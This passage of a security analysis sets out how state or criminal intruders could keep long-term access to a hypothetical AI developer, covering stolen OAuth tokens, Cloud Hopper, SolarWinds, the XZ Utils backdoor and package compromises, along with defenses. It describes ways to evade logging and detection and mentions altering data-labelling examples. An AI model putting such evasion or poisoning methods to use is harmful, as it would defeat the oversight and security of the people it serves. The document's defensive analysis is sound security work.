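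In June 2026, attackers broke into Klue, which sells software for tracking competitors, using a credential left over from a connection to another company's product that Klue had tested and abandoned. They planted code that collected customers' tokens for Salesforce, SharePoint, Google Drive, Slack and other services. Help Net Security's *Klue breach lead to Salesforce data theft, Huntress affected* (2026) reports that one customer, the security company Huntress, lost sales data this way.

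The other case began at Context.ai, an AI company. An employee of Vercel, a web-hosting company, had connected Context.ai's tool to a work Google account. Malware infected Context.ai in about February 2026, according to Trend Micro. Context.ai noticed an intruder in its cloud systems in March and blocked it, but that did not cut off access to its users' employers. The intruder had probably also taken users' OAuth tokens, and apparently used one to get into Vercel's Google accounts, Context.ai said in a statement quoted by The Hacker News (2026).

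Vercel (2026) reported that the attacker took over the employee's Google account, then the employee's Vercel account, and read secrets that some customers had stored with Vercel. It warned customers that deleting their projects would not be enough, because the stolen secrets could still give access to other systems. Vercel announced the incident in April and closed it on October 16.

These thefts look like the work of criminals. The Klue attackers sent ransom demands, someone using the name of a known extortion gang offered the Vercel data for $2 million, and Larsen and colleagues did not link the Drift thefts to any government. Criminals tend to use tokens quickly, so the cases are weak evidence of how long a patient intruder could keep one, but they show how much access a single small supplier can hold.

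### Evidence, removal and cost

| Foothold | Evidence it leaves | What removes it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen signing key | Sign-ins at a service that the identity provider has no record of approving | Replacing the key and clearing stored data that still relies on the old one | Risk of an outage; staff may have to sign in again |
| Rogue application | New applications or permissions in the audit log; one program reading a lot of mail | Deleting the application and any account or application that could recreate it | Working out which applications are legitimate |
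| Token stolen from a supplier | Traffic from an approved tool, perhaps in unusual amounts or from unfamiliar addresses | Revoking the token and replacing every secret the tool could read | The tool stops working; replacing secrets can take months |

All this evidence depends on logs. Someone can spot a forged token only by comparing the service's sign-ins with the identity provider's records, and a company often has only one of the two. Traffic from a stolen supplier token sets off no sign-in alarm, because the service has already approved the tool. The Drift group deleted the jobs it had used to export data, but the underlying logs survived, so customers could still check what it took. Microsoft found Midnight Blizzard by reviewing logs of programs that accessed mailboxes, but it already knew the group's habits well.

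The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended several ways to make stolen keys and tokens less useful, each already in use at one or more major cloud companies. One is to keep signing keys in an isolated system, such as a tamper-resistant device that signs tokens without releasing the key. An intruder who controls the sign-in server might still get the device to sign tokens, but could not copy the key. The board acknowledged that such devices may not handle the volume of sign-ins at the largest companies.

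Another option is to record every token as the identity provider issues it and refuse any that isn't on the list. Google rebuilt much of its sign-in system around this idea after a 2009 break-in by hackers it has since linked to Storm-0558. This approach works well for a company's own services, but not for outside services that accept the company's tokens, because they can't consult the list. A third option is to tie each token to one session or request, so that a thief who copies it can't use it elsewhere. Someone with the signing key could still make new tokens.

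Replacing keys often and automatically is probably the most useful measure against an intruder who wants to wait. With monthly replacement, which the board suggested as an example, Larkfield's intruder would have to steal about 24 keys to keep a working copy at all times for two years. If each theft carried a 5 percent chance of discovery, the intruder would have about a 29 percent chance (0.95^24) of stealing all 24 unnoticed, compared with 95 percent for a single theft. It could instead steal one key when Larkfield's model is ready, but until then it would need some other foothold on the sign-in server.

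### What this means for an AI developer

An AI developer that uses a cloud company's identity provider usually doesn't hold the signing key. This protects it from the original form of Golden SAML, in which an intruder takes the key from the victim's own server, but the developer depends on the cloud company to notice a theft and replace the key. In the Storm-0558 case, only Microsoft could identify most of the victims or shut out the group. Larkfield could run its own identity provider, but it would have to guard the key with a much smaller security team.

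Outside applications are a bigger everyday problem. AI researchers constantly try new tools, and many, such as coding assistants and meeting note-takers, need access to code, documents or email. Suppose Larkfield's staff have connected 200 outside applications, and each maker has a 1 percent chance per year of having its customers' tokens stolen. If the thefts are independent, the chance of at least one within two years is about 98 percent (1 − 0.99^400). At 0.1 percent per year, it is about 33 percent. If Larkfield kept only 40 applications, these chances would fall to about 55 and 8 percent.

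These rates are guesses, and most such thefts would matter little to Larkfield, because many applications can see only a calendar or a list of sales contacts. Larkfield should therefore start with the few applications that can read its code repositories, shared documents or chat. Requiring an administrator to approve any application with that much access would have made the fake Salesforce tool harder to install. Under this rule, researchers would have to wait for approval, and some might paste code into an unapproved tool instead.

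Old test accounts and abandoned prototypes gave attackers a way into both Microsoft and Klue, so they need separate attention. A research company creates them all the time, and the person who understood one may have left. Larkfield could give every account, application and token an expiry date, so that someone has to justify keeping it, but some experiments and automated jobs would then fail unexpectedly. Larkfield should also treat any company it acquires as untrusted until someone has checked its laptops, including those of engineers who start work on the first day.

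Larkfield can take most of these steps in its third year, though it will have more old accounts and applications to sort through. It can't recover logs it never kept. When the US Commerce Department learned that Storm-0558 had been reading its email, Microsoft switched on detailed logging, which recorded only what happened from then on. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended that cloud companies log all access to their signing keys and keep the logs for as long as a key is in use and at least two years afterward. It thought ten years might be appropriate for some of the most valuable logs. A developer that follows the same rule from its first year would have some chance of learning, before its most important training run, whether anyone had copied a key while the developer's security was still weak.

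## Access through suppliers: Operation Cloud Hopper and SolarWinds

Criminals stole tokens belonging to customers of the toolmakers Drift and Klue, which had limited access to those customers' accounts. Other suppliers have much more access. A managed service provider can sign in to its clients' servers as an administrator, and a company that sells network software may have a program running with wide permissions inside thousands of organizations. Chinese hackers used service providers in Operation Cloud Hopper, and Russian hackers used the software company SolarWinds.

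### Why suppliers suit a patient intruder

Suppose a state can break into a service provider with 500 clients for $10 million, or into any one client directly for $1 million. Going through the provider costs $20,000 per client. A state that already knows which five clients it wants would still do better to break into them directly, for $5 million. The provider is the better choice if the state expects to want more than ten clients, can't yet tell which ones it will want, or finds the clients it most wants too well defended to enter directly.

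Clients also expect a supplier's engineers to connect from outside, sign in as administrators and copy files, so an intruder who does the same with an engineer's password doesn't stand out.

An intruder can also stay in a supplier's network until one of the supplier's clients becomes interesting. Until then it leaves no trace in that client's network, so the client could search its own systems thoroughly and find nothing. Suppliers keep signing up new clients, so the intruder may later reach companies that did not exist when it broke in.

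### How Operation Cloud Hopper worked

The group behind Cloud Hopper is usually called APT10. PwC and BAE Systems made its method public in 2017 in *Operation Cloud Hopper*, a report based on their work for victims since late 2016. They judged that the group had almost certainly been targeting several providers since 2016 and had probably begun by 2014.

The group often started by sending phishing emails to a provider's employees. Once inside, it looked for administrators' passwords and jump servers, the computers that connect a provider's network to its clients' networks. It then signed in to a client's network with the provider's credentials and looked for documents to steal.

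The hackers often moved stolen files out through the provider or another client, bypassing the victim's own defenses. One company later found data from at least five other companies on its network, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation carried in Fox Business' *Major US companies breached, robbed, and spied on by Chinese hackers*.

The group kept access through unimportant machines as well as important ones, because administrators rarely look closely at minor servers. Kris McConkey, who led PwC's investigation, noticed that the hackers worked in shifts. A "Tuesday team" checked that the stolen passwords still worked, and others often followed a few days later to take data.

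### The providers and their clients

*Inside the West's failed fight against China's 'Cloud Hopper' hackers*, a Reuters investigation (Stubbs, Menn and Bing, 2019), named eight compromised providers: Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), IBM, Fujitsu, Tata Consultancy Services, NTT Data, Dimension Data, Computer Sciences Corporation and DXC Technology. The Wall Street Journal counted at least a dozen, including Canada's CGI and Finland's Tieto, and traced the earliest known client intrusion, at the mining company Rio Tinto, to 2013.

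The best-documented case is HPE. Its predecessor, Hewlett Packard, found malicious code on a server in 2012, and outside experts then found infections dating back to at least January 2010. The company planned to remove all the footholds it knew of at once. The hackers came back, and this cycle continued for at least five years. They often took large amounts of data just before a planned removal, and several times they copied whole directories of credentials, which let them impersonate hundreds of employees.

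The hackers may have known when HPE was about to remove them. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that the hackers had gained access to HPE's incident response team, watched it clean systems, and then got back in. The Journal found that HPE was so overrun that it told clients they were safe without noticing that the hackers had re-entered their networks.

The intruders may not have kept a single foothold for all five years. Western officials told Reuters that several Chinese groups took part, and the 2010 infections predate the provider campaign that PwC and US prosecutors describe. This matters little to a client, because intruders could use the provider's connection to the client's network for much of that time.

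HPE also passed compromised systems to DXC, which it created in 2017 by merging its services business with Computer Sciences Corporation. By late 2016, HPE's investigators had counted up to 122 compromised systems that HPE managed and another 102 that were due to go to DXC. DXC said the hackers had not materially affected it, or any customer whose systems it controlled, since it was founded. But a company can evidently inherit an intrusion when it is founded, and Microsoft probably inherited one through Affirmed Networks.

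### Clients who were not told

Clients often couldn't protect themselves because nobody had warned them. In 2015, investigators found that at least four HP machines dedicated to Sabre, which runs reservation systems for hotels and airlines, were sending large amounts of data to an outside server. Two former employees told Stubbs and colleagues that managers cautioned them against telling Sabre everything. Sabre said its own investigation found no loss of traveler data, but declined to comment on other data.

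The following year, HPE's lawyers issued a memo forbidding staff to discuss one investigation outside the project. Other providers also kept quiet about warnings from the US government. "We can't force their hand," said Jeanette Manfra, a senior official at the Department of Homeland Security. The department later began trying to change federal contracts to require providers to cooperate with investigations. HPE said it had worked diligently for its customers and strongly disputed that it had not cooperated fully with the authorities.

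Suspected Chinese spies broke into the network of the Swedish telecommunications company Ericsson five times between 2014 and 2017. In 2016, its security team found that they were getting in through a connection with HPE, but Ericsson still couldn't always tell what they wanted. They sometimes collected project schedules, and once went after product manuals that were already partly public.

### The 2018 indictment

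In December 2018, the United States charged two Chinese men, Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong, with conspiracy to commit computer intrusions and other crimes. According to the US Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Hackers Associated With The Ministry Of State Security Charged*, they worked for a Chinese company and acted with the Tianjin bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. The indictment alleges that the campaign against service providers began by about 2014 and reached victims in at least 12 countries. Prosecutors also accused the group of stealing from more than 45 technology companies and US agencies in a separate campaign that began around 2006.

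No court has tested these allegations, and China has denied any part in stealing trade secrets. Several US allies publicly supported the accusation. The charges may not have ended the campaign. The Journal reviewed data showing thousands of internet addresses still reporting to the group's network between April and mid-November 2019.

Cloud Hopper is strong evidence that a state can stay inside suppliers' networks for years, but weaker evidence of pre-positioning, because most of the known victims already had something worth stealing and the hackers took it during the campaign. The regular password checks show that the hackers also wanted to be able to return.

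### SolarWinds, step by step

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that organizations use to monitor their networks. About 33,000 of the company's more than 300,000 customers used Orion, according to Krebs on Security (2020). The hackers, whom the United States and others have linked to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, tampered with Orion.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| January 2019 or earlier | The hackers gain access to SolarWinds' internal systems |
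| October 2019 | They test whether they can insert harmless code into an Orion release |
| February 2020 | They begin inserting a backdoor into new versions |
| March to June 2020 | SolarWinds distributes the tampered versions to customers |
| About May 2020 | The hackers start working inside chosen victims' networks |
| June 2020 | They remove their code from SolarWinds' build system |
| December 12, 2020 | SolarWinds learns of the attack |

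Investigators moved the date of entry back as they learned more. In January 2021, SolarWinds traced the earliest suspicious activity to September 2019. In May 2021, its report *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* put the hackers' entry at least nine months before the October 2019 test. The company still didn't know how they had got in, but thought the most likely explanations were a zero-day in another company's product, password guessing or tricking staff.

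The hackers changed SolarWinds' build system so that it added the backdoor to the finished software, without changing the source code that the company's engineers wrote and reviewed. Customers received the software as an ordinary update from a company they trusted.

Before December 2020, two customers reported suspicious activity that SolarWinds now thinks may have been related to the SUNBURST backdoor. According to SolarWinds' *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST*, the company investigated the first report with the customer and two outside security companies, but none of them found the backdoor. The security company FireEye, itself a victim, eventually raised the alarm, IT World Canada reported. By then, the hackers had been in SolarWinds' systems, continuously or on and off, for about 23 months.

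### Bulk access first, targets second

Up to 18,000 customers downloaded a tampered version. Some never installed it, and others installed it on servers without internet access, where the backdoor couldn't contact the hackers. SolarWinds estimated that the hackers then broke into fewer than 100 customers. The company had an interest in a low number, but the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jen Psaki and Deputy National Security Advisor* (2021) gave a similar count of nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. Nevo's figure of more than 200 may include victims whom the group reached in other ways. Even 200 would be about 1 percent of the 18,000.

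The hackers chose which victims to pursue after breaking in. Their backdoor lay dormant on each machine for at least two weeks, then contacted a server they controlled. Microsoft's *Deep dive into the Solorigate second-stage activation* (2021) found that nothing significant followed on most of the machines it examined. Microsoft estimated that the hackers spent about a month selecting victims and preparing separate tools for them. It suggested that they removed their code from the build system in June because they had reached enough interesting targets.

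For those targets, the hackers used a second backdoor and took care to hide its connection to Orion, so that if a victim found it, they would lose access to that victim without exposing the whole operation. They also attacked victims' sign-in systems, which let them forge tokens and keep access without Orion. Many of the companies they chose made technology products, and Anne Neuberger, the White House official who led the response, warned that the hackers could use those products to launch further intrusions.

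In the SolarWinds operation, a state therefore judged its victims' value after gaining access, but this took weeks, and Larkfield's intruder would have to wait years. Tampered software is poorly suited to a long wait because any copy could be discovered. If each copy had a 1 in 10,000 chance of discovery per year, the chance of at least one discovery within a year would be about 83 percent for 18,000 copies and about 1 percent for 100 copies. Access held at a service provider avoids this problem, since there may be nothing to find in the client's network. The longest wait in the SolarWinds case was also at the supplier, where the hackers had access for more than a year before any customer received the backdoor.

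### Which suppliers could expose an AI developer

An intruder would gain very different things from each of Larkfield's suppliers. A cloud host, which may own the training machines, is the most valuable supplier to compromise. Data-labelling firms employ people to write and grade the examples that developers use to refine a model after its main training. An intruder could learn from these firms' files what a developer is trying to teach its models, and could also alter the examples. Contractors and outsourced IT staff may have accounts on the internal network, while support and analytics services mostly hold information about customers.

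Public incidents from 2025 and 2026 involve all of these, but few involve a known state.

| Kind of supplier | Incident | Was a state involved? |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud host | Theft from an AI data center, reported to TIME in 2025 | Not publicly stated |
| Data labelling | Scale AI's project files left open, 2025 | No sign of one; a careless setting exposed the files |
| Outsourcing and software firms | BRICKSTORM, 2025 | Google suspects links to China |
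| Analytics | Mixpanel, 2025 | No attacker publicly named |
| Sales and support chat | Drift, 2025 | Google named no government |
| Competitor tracking | Klue, 2026 | Apparently criminals |

In June 2025, Business Insider reported that Scale AI, one of the largest data-labelling firms, had kept project documents for Google, Meta and xAI in online files that anyone with the link could open. Scale AI then turned off public sharing. A state could have read these files without hacking anyone, and doing so would have left little trace.

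OpenAI's incident was a real but minor break-in at a supplier. OpenAI used Mixpanel to track activity on the website for its API, the service through which programmers connect to its models. In November 2025, an attacker exported data from Mixpanel's systems, including some API customers' names, email addresses and approximate locations. OpenAI said that the attacker had not obtained conversations, passwords or keys, and it stopped using Mixpanel. A customer list could help someone write convincing phishing emails, but it doesn't give them access to OpenAI's network.

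BRICKSTORM comes closest to Cloud Hopper, since the intruders apparently used some victims to reach others, but nobody has publicly reported that they reached an AI developer this way. There is very strong evidence that states break in through suppliers and that AI developers' suppliers have weaknesses, but no public evidence that a state has exploited those weaknesses to reach an AI developer.

### What contracts, separation and monitoring leave open

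Larkfield could require each supplier to report intrusions within a few days, keep logs for several years and let outside investigators examine its systems. These terms would have helped Sabre, whose provider knew more than it shared, but not SolarWinds' customers before December 2020, because SolarWinds didn't know about the intrusion. If a provider discovers 40 percent of state intrusions within a year and tells clients about half of those, Larkfield would hear of 20 percent. If the provider always obeyed a reporting clause, Larkfield would hear of 40 percent, and the other 60 percent would stay hidden from both companies. A provider that fears lawsuits may also be slow to decide that something counts as an intrusion.

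Giving each client separate administrator access limits an intruder's ability to move between clients. Many of HPE's compromised machines served several clients, so breaking into one exposed all of them. Larkfield could insist on accounts and jump servers that its provider uses for no one else, require the provider's engineers to sign in through Larkfield's identity provider, and approve each session for a few hours. An intruder would then have to compromise one of the engineers assigned to Larkfield and wait for an approved session. That is harder, but a patient intruder may manage it. A cloud host's access is harder to separate because the host controls the machines themselves.

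Customers who ran the tampered version of Orion on a server without internet access were safe from that backdoor, so the useful separation for such software is from the internet. Larkfield could let its management tools contact only a short list of approved addresses, though this works less well for tools that run in the supplier's own cloud.

SolarWinds now builds its software in three separate environments, each with different credentials, and compares the results. The comparison would reveal a backdoor inserted in one environment, but not one added to the source code before the builds began, because all three versions would contain it.

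Monitoring a supplier's connections can catch an intruder whom the supplier has missed. PwC first saw the scale of Cloud Hopper during a routine audit of a client in early 2016. But Orin Paliwoda, an FBI agent on the case, said that the hackers "basically look like any other traffic". Larkfield would therefore need to know what its provider's engineers normally do. Short connections to several machines, some lasting only five seconds, were one sign that APT10 was checking its access, but a provider's own automated checks may look much the same.

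The SolarWinds hackers also made monitoring harder by switching off logging before periods of heavy activity and switching it back on afterward, according to Microsoft. They used different file names and internet addresses on each machine, so a victim that found one compromised machine couldn't find the others by searching for the same details. Larkfield could send copies of its logs to a system that suppliers can't reach and treat any gap as suspicious. That would reveal an intruder working inside Larkfield's network, but not one still waiting at the provider. Only the provider can look for that intruder, and Larkfield would have to trust its findings.

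## Patient infiltration of open-source software

Larkfield can ask its service provider whether anyone has broken in, but it has no contract with most of the people who write its software. Programmers share reusable code, known as packages, through free public indexes such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. A package that other software needs to work is called a dependency, and many dependencies have dependencies of their own. The systems that train and run an AI model can contain thousands of packages, few of which the developer chose deliberately.

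When a researcher installs one of these packages, her laptop usually fetches everything it depends on automatically, often in the newest version, without showing her any of the code. In March 2026, for example, 2,337 packages depended on LiteLLM, a tool that connects programs to many companies' AI models, according to a finding by Daniel Hnyk reported in *LiteLLM Hack* (Willison, 2026). Of these, 88 percent set no version limit that would have kept out the malicious releases attackers published that month.

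Many widely used packages rely on one or two volunteers. XZ Utils is a set of compression tools that comes with most versions of Linux, the operating system on most servers. Two people made 96 percent of the changes to its code, according to a University of Calgary course blog, and one of them was preparing a backdoor.

### How "Jia Tan" took over XZ Utils

Lasse Collin and a few helpers designed XZ's file format between 2005 and 2008, and Collin maintained the project without pay. In October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan submitted a small, harmless improvement. More followed, and they seem fine even in hindsight, according to the *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), a reconstruction from the project's emails and change records.

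In April 2022, a "Jigar Kumar" began complaining that Collin was slow to accept Tan's work, although Collin had already accepted four of Tan's changes. A "Dennis Ens" joined in the next month. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health issues and that XZ was "an unpaid hobby project". Ens said he was sorry and suggested that Collin hand over part of the work. By the end of June, Collin was calling Tan "practically a co-maintainer already". Many of the email addresses in this exchange never turned up anywhere else online, even in leaked data, so the complainers were probably fake identities.

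By the end of 2022, Tan could change the code directly, and in March 2023 Tan published a first release. Much of Tan's work over the next year looked like ordinary maintenance. But in June 2023, someone using the name "Hans Jansen" contributed code that sped up one calculation and later gave the backdoor a place to attach. In July, Tan turned off that feature in Google's automated tests of XZ, a change that may have been innocent. In January 2024, Tan moved the project's website to a service Tan controlled.

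### The backdoor and the half-second delay

Tan planted the backdoor in February 2024, in two parts. Most of it went into the public code repository, disguised as sample files for testing the compression software. Reviewers don't read such files as code. Tan put the script that extracted the backdoor and switched it on only in the release file, the packaged download from which the makers of Linux distributions (versions of Linux) build their own copies. Release files normally contain some extra generated files, so the addition didn't look suspicious.

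The target was SSH, the program that administrators use to sign in to Linux servers remotely. SSH doesn't use XZ itself, but Debian, Ubuntu, Fedora and some other distributions modify it in a way that loads XZ's code. On those systems, the attacker could have run any command without signing in. Distributions that don't make this change, such as Arch and Gentoo, were safe.

AI clusters usually run Linux, often one of the affected distributions. The attacker would still have needed to connect to a server, and firewalls block most such connections from the internet. But an intruder already in Larkfield's office network could have used the backdoor to move to other machines without stealing another password.

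In early March, testing tools began reporting errors in the new version. Tan published a misleading fix, then a second version that corrected the backdoor's actual mistakes. Jansen reappeared and asked Debian to adopt the second version, and Tan asked Ubuntu to do the same. Meanwhile, the developers of another program had removed the link between XZ and SSH from their code during a routine cleanup, which would apparently have disabled the backdoor in later versions of Linux. Routine changes can ruin years of an attacker's preparation, as the objection about fast-changing companies suggests.

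Andres Freund, a software engineer, noticed that SSH sign-ins were using a lot of processor time on his test installations of Debian. A rejected sign-in took 0.807 seconds, compared with 0.299 seconds before he installed the new XZ. He traced the extra half-second to the backdoor, which was slowly searching SSH's memory. He warned Debian and other distributions privately on March 28, 2024. The next day he published *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024), in which he described himself as "not a security researcher". By then, the backdoor had reached mostly pre-release software, including Debian's test versions and the beta of Fedora 40, but it might have reached the finished versions if it had run faster.

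### Who was responsible

Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was. The Intercept (2024) called the operation sophisticated and meticulous, and neither Tan nor Collin replied to its questions. In *Analysis on who is Jia Tan, and who he could work for* (Bachmeyer, 2024), an exchange on a public mailing list, Alejandro Colomar looked for clues in the timestamps in XZ's change history, then admitted a mistake in his analysis. An attacker can also fake timestamps.

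Freund thought it unlikely that a hacker had taken over an honest developer's account, because Tan had discussed the supposed fixes on several mailing lists. Schneier (2024) reported evidence that supports Freund's view in *XZ Utils Backdoor*. In 2021, someone used the account to replace a function in another project with a less secure one, and no one noticed. Schneier also noted that no one had seen the code the attacker planned to run, which might have revealed a motive.

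A state is the most natural suspect, because few criminals would work for more than two years before earning anything. But this inference isn't strong, because a criminal might have sold secret access to a large share of the world's Linux servers for more than the price of the most expensive zero-days, which would have been good pay for one skilled programmer.

### The PyTorch nightly compromise

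PyTorch is a software library that many AI researchers use to build and train models. Its "nightly" versions, which let people try changes before an official release, depended on a package called torchtriton that PyTorch distributed from its own index. In December 2022, someone uploaded a malicious package with the same name to PyPI. PyPI's copy took precedence in the standard installer, so people who used it to install the nightly version on Linux between December 25 and 30 got the malicious package.

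Security specialists call this dependency confusion. The attacker only had to notice that the name was free on PyPI and write some code, without winning anyone's trust. That could take a few days, although the time this attacker spent is unknown.

The code collected the machine's name, the username, SSH keys, the first 1,000 files in the user's home folder, and settings that often include passwords. PyTorch reported that the code skipped files larger than about 100 kilobytes, so it could not have taken the weights of a large model. But a stolen SSH key might give access to a server that holds them.

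PyTorch did not publish a count of affected machines. Wiz's *Malicious PyTorch dependency 'torchtriton' on PyPI* treated every machine that downloaded the nightly build as infected. But PyTorch said the malicious code ran only if a program specifically loaded the package, which PyTorch did not do by default, so the number of people who lost data may be much smaller than the number of downloads.

PyTorch learned of the problem on December 30. It removed the affected nightly versions, renamed the dependency, and registered a harmless placeholder on PyPI. The uploader claimed that they meant no harm and had deleted the data, but Wiz noted that nobody had verified this.

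### Criminal compromises in 2025 and 2026

Most of the recent attackers have been criminals who want passwords and keys. In late 2025, the Shai-Hulud 2.0 worm stole developers' secrets through hundreds of npm packages, according to Techzine. Such worms use stolen publishing credentials to infect more packages.

In March 2026, a group called TeamPCP used an access token it had taken from the security scanner Trivy three weeks earlier, Akamai reported. LiteLLM used Trivy, and LiteLLM's credentials leaked. TeamPCP then published two malicious versions of LiteLLM. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counted more than 119,000 downloads in the 2 hours and 32 minutes before PyPI blocked them, though LiteLLM put the exposure at about 40 minutes. In August, the security firm Hudson Rock linked a 153-gigabyte archive of the stolen data to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Amazon's cloud service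 and Samsung, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026).

In May, the same group spread 84 malicious packages through TanStack, a popular set of JavaScript tools (Paganini, 2026, *OpenAI hit by supply chain attack linked to malicious TanStack packages*). LiteLLM reported that the wider campaign reached more than 170 npm packages and the official Python package of the French AI developer Mistral.

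Attackers hit more AI tools that autumn, and nobody has publicly named a government as responsible.

- On October 8, attackers released a malicious version of software for running AI agents on the Tensorlake cloud service. Researchers caught it after about 11 minutes, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026).
- On October 21, LiteLLM's own release system published another malicious version.
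- On October 29, malicious versions of Anthropic's Claude Code extension were available for about 11 hours in the marketplace of Cursor, a code editor. They tried to install a backdoor, and up to 5,000 users may have been affected, Thoughtworks' *Attackers are targeting the AI tools that produce our software* reports.
- On November 17, attackers published two malicious versions of Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building AI agents. PyPI blocked the first after 31 minutes and the second about eight minutes after its upload. TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* estimated about 150 downloads.

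### Axios and OpenAI

The clearest state-linked case is Axios, a JavaScript package for sending web requests, whose main version had more than 100 million downloads a week. On March 31, 2026, attackers published two versions that installed a backdoor. *North Korea-Nexus Threat Actor Compromises Widely Used Axios NPM Package* (Larsen, Lenz and colleagues, 2026) attributes the attack to UNC1069, a group with links to North Korea that hacks for money, because the backdoor was an updated form of one the group had used before and the attackers' infrastructure overlapped with the group's. In August, Amazon linked a North Korean group to the broader surge in attacks on open-source packages, according to *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage* (Udinmwen, 2026).

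The Axios attackers spent about two weeks deceiving the project's lead maintainer. *Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026) reproduces his account. Someone posing as a company founder invited him to a convincing Slack workspace with fake staff profiles, then to a video meeting. During the meeting, a message said that something on his computer was out of date, and the "update" he installed gave the attackers control of the computer. They published through his npm account and used his access to delete users' reports of the attack.

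An automated process that signs OpenAI's Mac apps downloaded and ran one of these versions. The process had access to the certificate that proves an app comes from OpenAI. *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (OpenAI, 2026) concludes that the attackers probably did not get the certificate, but the company replaced it anyway. OpenAI found no evidence that they had reached its intellectual property. This is the closest public case to a state-linked group reaching a leading AI developer through software it trusted. But the attackers hit everyone who installed those versions, and nothing suggests that they were after OpenAI's models.

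OpenAI then sped up its plans to block newly published packages. About six weeks later, the TanStack attack infected two employees' devices that had not yet received the new settings, according to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026). The attackers took a limited number of credentials from internal code repositories. OpenAI found no sign that anyone had used them, but it had to replace its signing certificates again.

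### Slow and fast compromises compared

| Case | Preparation | Reach | Time to discovery | Who |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XZ Utils, 2024 | About 28 months | A few mostly pre-release versions of Linux | 33 days | Unknown |
| PyTorch nightly, 2022 | Unknown, possibly days | No count published | Up to 5 days | Unknown |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | About 4 weeks | 119,000 downloads | 1 hour 19 minutes | Criminals |
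| Axios, March 2026 | About 2 weeks | No count published | About 40 minutes | North Korea-linked, for money |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Unknown | No count published | Under 2 hours | Not publicly named |
| Agent Framework, November 2026 | Unknown | About 150 downloads | Up to 31 minutes | Not publicly named |

The fast attackers did better by most measures. Their malware began stealing credentials as soon as someone installed it. This made it easy to notice, but it still stole thousands, whereas the XZ attacker has no known victims.

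A state that wants access in three years might still prefer the slow method. Like an intruder at a service provider, a trusted maintainer can wait without touching any target's network. The maintainer can then publish malicious code when there is something worth stealing. A state could also run several such accounts. If it had an independent 20 percent chance of becoming a maintainer of each of ten projects, its chance of succeeding with at least one would be about 89 percent (1 − 0.8^10).

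A fast compromise can also lead to lasting access. Larsen and colleagues thought hundreds of thousands of stolen secrets could be circulating after the attacks of March 2026, and a state could buy some of them. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* (2026) reports that the Agent Framework malware also requested new tokens from cloud services, so replacing stored passwords would not have been enough. Under some conditions, the Tensorlake malware could wipe a victim's home folder if the victim canceled a stolen token.

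### Pinned versions, waiting periods and internal mirrors

Larkfield can pin its packages by recording the exact version and cryptographic fingerprint of each one and installing nothing else. PyPI estimated that 40 to 50 percent of LiteLLM installations during the March attack took whatever version was newest. Larkfield can also refuse any version less than a few days old. A three-day wait, the example PyPI gives, would have kept out every malicious release from 2026 in the table, but it would have kept out torchtriton for only the first three of its five days.

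Pinning delays a slow attack only until the next upgrade, and a short waiting period doesn't stop one. XZ's first malicious version was 33 days old when Freund raised the alarm, so a 30-day wait would have ended on March 25, three days too early. Waiting also relies on someone else to install or scan the package first. It can delay urgent security fixes, and LiteLLM worries that attackers can use AI agents to turn a published fix into an attack before users upgrade. PyPI therefore recommends letting security updates bypass the wait.

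An internal mirror, a company's own store of approved packages, would have stopped the torchtriton trick if Larkfield's mirror had held only PyTorch's copy. Eric Paulsen of the software company Coder told Help Net Security that companies should combine a mirror with build machines that they delete after each job, credentials that expire within an hour, and a block on outgoing connections to unapproved addresses. These measures limit what a credential thief can steal and where they can send it. The block on outgoing connections would not have stopped the XZ backdoor, which waited for the attacker to connect to it. A mirror that saves a malicious version can also prolong an attack, because computers can keep installing that version after the public index has removed it.

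### Reproducible builds and signed provenance

A build is reproducible if anyone who starts from the same source code gets an identical finished file. Outsiders can then check whether someone tampered with the file along the way. Jia Tan's second contribution to XZ was a fix for an apparent problem with reproducible builds.

For XZ, the result would have depended on which source files the builds used. As with SolarWinds' comparison of three builds, two people who both started from Tan's tampered release file would have got matching results. Building from the public repository would have left out the script that activated the backdoor. Arch Linux switched to building from the repository on the day Freund sent his private warning. Building this way makes hiding code harder, but a future attacker could put the whole backdoor in the repository and rely on nobody reading it closely.

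Signed provenance is a cryptographically signed record of where and how a package was built. PyPI's Trusted Publishers system can attach these records and replaces long-lived publishing tokens with ones that expire quickly. LiteLLM adopted the system after the March attack. LiteLLM said that in October its own release system "built, signed and published" the malicious version. It initially reported that the attacker used one engineer's account to change the release process, a second to approve the release, and a third to delete records, but it later corrected parts of that report.

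A careful check might still have caught the attack, because the build records for LiteLLM's container image named a source repository with an extra hyphen in its name. ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Affected by Supply Chain Attack Involving Malicious TanStack Packages* reports that the TeamPCP malware could also produce valid records. Adebayo (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*, described a weakness in npm's version of the system. Signed provenance still helps against the theft of a single publishing token, but it offers no protection against someone like Tan, who was entitled to publish XZ and whose signature would have been genuine.

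### Paying maintainers

Funding open-source projects is the best defense against this kind of slow attack, because Tan exploited Collin's exhaustion. With a paid colleague, Collin might have resisted the pressure to share control, and a second reviewer might have questioned the new test files. Grants already pay for two security staff at the foundation behind PyPI, who helped LiteLLM recover in March.

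Larkfield couldn't afford a part-time reviewer for every package it uses. At $50,000 a year each, reviewers for 2,000 packages would cost $100 million a year. Covering only the 40 most important packages, such as those that run on every server or handle sign-ins, would cost $2 million a year. Those 40 are hard to identify, since few people would have listed a compression tool among the programs that protect remote sign-ins.

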